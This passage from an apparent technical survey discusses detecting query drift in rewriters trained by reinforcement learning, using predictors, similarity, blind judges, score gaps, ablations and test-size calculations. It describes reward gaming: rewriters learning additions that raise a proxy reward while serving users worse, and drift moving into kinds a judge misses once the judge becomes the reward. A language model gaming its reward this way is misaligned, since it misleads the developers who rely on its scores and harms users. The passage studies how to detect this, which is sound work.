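Even a correlation of 0.436 accounts for only 19% of the variation in performance. The predictors' accuracy depended more on the collection than on the ranker, so a predictor validated on one collection may not work on another. *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023) improved some predictors for two neural retrievers by comparing documents' learned vectors instead of their word counts, but accuracy still varied a lot with the type of query.

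Measuring drift requires comparing rewrites of the same query, but most of these tests compare different queries. In *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*, Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) checked several predictors on 172 rewrites of 43 queries. The best predictor's rank correlation with NDCG@10 was 0.383 for the rewrites and 0.440 for the original queries. But they pooled the rewrites of all 43 queries, so a predictor could do well just by telling easy topics from hard ones.

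*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by comparing 30 rewrites of each of 56 queries, with both word-matching and neural retrieval. Predictors reliably found rewrites that led to better generated answers than the original query. Simple predictors that used only the query and collection statistics often did as well as those that also examined the retrieved results.

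Le and colleagues' results with neural retrievers are much less encouraging. On TREC web queries with BGE, always using the best single rewriting method gave an NDCG@10 of 0.600, and none of the learned or predictive selection methods did better. With SPLADE on a second group of datasets, these selection methods scored 0.22 to 0.28, while the original queries scored 0.525. Losses that large suggest a more basic problem than imprecise prediction, perhaps that the rewrites were in a form the retriever could not handle.

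Even a perfect predictor would miss some drift, because it estimates whether a search worked well for the query the system ran, not for what the user wanted. If a user wants to watch people eat and the rewriter produces "how to make crepe cake", the search may return excellent recipe videos, with high clarity and a high NQC. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) applied NQC and other predictors to the first queries written by search agents trained with reinforcement learning, but it compared the predictions with answer quality, not with drift.

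### Similarity between the query and the rewrite

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Developers can compare a query's vector a with a rewrite's vector b using cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The calculation is cheap and needs no labels or search results.

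Changing one word can matter a lot to the user but barely lower the similarity score, as a simple model shows. Suppose every word has its own direction and a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. Replacing "before" with "after" in "Is it safe to take ibuprofen before a blood test" changes the question but keeps nine of its ten words, so the similarity is 0.90. A helpful rewrite can score much lower, as it did on word overlap in the contract example.

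Real embedding models account for word order and related meanings, so their numbers will differ. But they still have to represent a whole text in one vector, and a single word is often a small part of that text. Collins-Thompson and Bennett point out that even "cat" and "cats" can have different topics, because *Cats* is also a musical.

Similarity is therefore most useful for catching large changes, such as a question about contracts that becomes one about cake. Developers could check their model by collecting pairs of queries in which one word changes what the user needs, along with pairs of paraphrases. If the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can separate them.

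### A judge that doesn't know the reward

A person or language model can judge whether a rewrite has drifted by reading it alongside the original query and the user's context. The judge should not know the reward or which rewriter produced the text, because either could influence the verdict. WeFair's judge also had the user's next query.

Judges make mistakes, and developers can correct for them if people have checked a sample that contains enough drifted rewrites. The share of rewrites that a judge flags is

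flagged = drift × detection rate + (1 − drift) × false alarm rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

drift = (flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If a judge detects 80% of drifted rewrites and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones, a true drift rate of 5% appears as 6.9%, and a true rate of 10% appears as 10.7%. The judge's errors shrink the 5-point difference to less than 4 points.

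A judge can also examine the results instead of the rewrite. In Le and colleagues' benchmark, a language model graded each retrieved document from 0 to 3 against the user's query, not the rewrite. With BM25, choosing rewrites by these grades worked better than the other methods. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, a reranker judged documents against the original query, and its feedback raised Recall@100 by up to 14.5% on the 2021 queries when the rewrites were imaginary documents. Both results suggest that judging against the original query detects useful differences, but neither gives a drift rate.

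Liang and colleagues propose giving a language model the same mixed set of documents that their human participants saw. The model's ranking shows whether it prefers documents from the original query or the expanded one. Developers can then read the documents behind each decision. Liang and colleagues report that an initial version reproduced users' preferences, but give no accuracy figures.

A judge will still miss needs that neither the query nor the context reveals, such as when a user who types "python" wants to read about snakes. A judge can also share the reward model's preferences, especially if both come from the same family of language models, so hiding the reward is not enough to make the judge independent.

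### Scoring each response twice

When a generative model answers the rewrite, a developer can score its response once against the rewrite and once against the user's original prompt:

gap = score against the rewrite − score against the original.

In the earlier contract example, the general answer scores 0.9 against the rewritten question and 0.3 against the user's original question, a gap of 0.6, while the answer about Ohio scores the same against both.

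How the gap changes during training is more informative than its size at any one point. In this invented run, the reward is the score against the rewrite.

| Training step | Against the rewrite | Against the original | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 600 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

At step 400, the score against the original query has barely fallen, but the gap has more than tripled since step 200. Developers who tracked the gap would notice the drift before users got clearly worse answers.

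A growing gap doesn't always mean drift. If a user types something vague and the rewriter works out what they meant, the response may score higher against the clear rewrite than against the vague original. Someone has to read the cases with the largest gaps to tell clarification from drift. The gap also doesn't reveal additions that are compatible with both prompts, such as the Mediterranean road in the image of a car, because the image could score well against either one.

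Checking answers against a list of required facts avoids the problem of vague wording. Arabzadeh and colleagues used a benchmark with such lists, which a rewriter can't change. Human assessors wrote the facts, called nuggets, for each information need and marked each one as vital or useful. The rewrites with the best retrieval scores often did not produce the answers that covered the most nuggets, so a developer who checked only retrieval could choose the wrong rewrite.

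### Removing what the rewriter added

A developer can also delete an addition from a rewrite and run the search again. The difference in score is the reward the rewriter got for the addition. In the example from the theory discussion, "matcha crepe cake eating videos" scored 0.7, with 0.3 for serving the user and 0.4 for other things. Deleting "matcha" lowers the score to 0.5 but raises the part for serving the user to 0.4. An addition that raises the reward while making results worse for the user is the clearest sign that the reward is encouraging drift. In practice, a developer can't observe how well a rewrite serves the user and would need a separate judge or human labels to estimate it.

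Removing inserted answers from DeepRetrieval's queries showed that this method can separate one kind of added content from the rest of a rewrite. Nobody has applied it to additions in general. It also cannot detect drift caused by leaving something out. To find that drift, developers can restore each missing part of the original query and search again. Testing one term at a time misses terms that cause drift only in combination, but trying every combination soon takes too many searches, because ten additions have 1,024 subsets.

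### When a check becomes the reward

Any of these measures could also serve as a reward, but it would then stop being an independent check. Training would favour rewrites that the measure scores too highly, as with the fixed checks discussed earlier.

Suppose 5% of rewrites drift, and a judge flags 4% of rewrites and misses the other 1%. Training the rewriter against this judge might eliminate the kind of drift it flags and increase the kind it misses from 1% to 6%. The judge would then flag no drift, although the true rate had risen from 5% to 6%.

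*VQPP* (2026) used a performance predictor as a reward for video search. A language model wrote two rewrites of each query, the predictor scored them without the original query, and DPO trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Recall@10 rose from 47.28% for the original queries to 47.62% for the rewrites. On the same video collection, the predictor's estimates correlated only 0.41 with actual recall, and longer queries tended to do better. The trained model wrote more descriptive, visually concrete queries. Such queries may help a search find the right video, but rewarding them also encourages the model to invent details. *VQPP* reports no measure of drift.

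Wang, Macdonald and Ounis based half of their reward on a predictor and half on word overlap with another user's query that had led to the same relevant document. With one ranker, adding the predictor raised NDCG@10 from 0.516 to 0.552, a gain that was not statistically significant. They argue that the predictor helps to avoid the topical drift of ordinary paraphrasing, but they did not measure drift separately. The predictor's scores could not confirm the claim, because the rewriter had been trained to raise them.

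Using a measure to choose the best of many checkpoints makes it less reliable for detecting drift, though less than training on it does. Developers can protect a check by using it only for the final evaluation, on prompts not used for training or checkpoint selection. Having people read a random sample of the rewrites that the judge accepted also helps, because reading only the flagged ones cannot reveal what the judge misses.

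### A combined test

No published experiment combines these measurements to test whether training on a score increases drift. A developer could do so by adding several checkpoints and the unchanged query to the before-and-after comparison described at the start, using the same held-out prompts throughout. Including the unchanged query shows whether rewriting does more good than harm.

| Step | What researchers have tried | What remains a proposal |
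|---|---|---|
| Choose held-out prompts, with extra ambiguous and rare ones | TREC chose such topics to test search systems | Doing so to measure drift in trained rewriters |
| Run the unchanged query, the untrained rewriter and checkpoints | Jiang and colleagues compared retrieval scores for the original query and for one model before and after training | Comparing drift rates at successive checkpoints |
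| Record per-query losses, URisk and TRisk | Researchers have used these measures on search systems | Using them throughout a rewriter's training |
| Have a judge count drift without knowing the reward or the rewriter | Ren and colleagues used a judge on finished rewriters | Hiding both from the judge and comparing rates before and after training |
| Track the gap between the two response scores | Shen and colleagues calculated both for some queries, as part of a reward | Tracking the gap as a separate check |
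| Remove additions and restore omissions | Jiang and colleagues removed inserted answers | Testing other additions and all omissions |

CoRe's weekly gate is a partial precedent for testing successive models, but it doesn't compare rewrites with users' queries.

The 2013 TREC track is a useful model for choosing prompts. Collins-Thompson and colleagues drew rare queries from search logs, keeping those under ten words that several people had typed and commercial search engines handled poorly. For broader queries, they listed the separate needs a searcher might have. Someone who types "ham radio" might want to get a licence, build a station or find a particular shop. Participants received only the query until they had submitted their results. In a drift test, each need could be a separate case with its own labels, so a rewriter that always chose the licence would do badly on the others.

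Over-sampling one group of queries makes the raw drift rate misleading, so developers should weight each group's drift rate by the group's share of real traffic. Suppose ambiguous queries make up 20% of traffic but half of the test, and a rewriter drifts on 18% of them and on 3% of clear queries. The raw rate is 10.5%, but the rate for real traffic is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 3% = 6%.

The test also has to be large enough. To tell a drift rate of 5% from one of 10%, with a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each rewriter needs

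n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05² ≈ 435 prompts.

The value 0.075 is the average of the two rates, and 0.925 is 1 minus that average. Many of the search experiments used only 43 queries, so these rates would be about two and four drifted queries.

The figure of 435 assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and a separate random sample for each rewriter. With the judge that detects 80% of drift and wrongly flags 3% of faithful rewrites, the requirement rises to about 850. Using the same prompts for both rewriters can lower the requirement. If 7% of prompts drift only after training and 2% only before, a paired test with a perfect judge needs about 280 prompts. Weighting the results of a test that over-samples some queries can raise the requirement again. A developer who wants a separate result for ambiguous queries needs enough prompts in that group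 alone.

Testing many checkpoints also increases the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real chance is somewhat lower. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing in advance one checkpoint to compare with the untrained rewriter, and using the others only to see when drift began.
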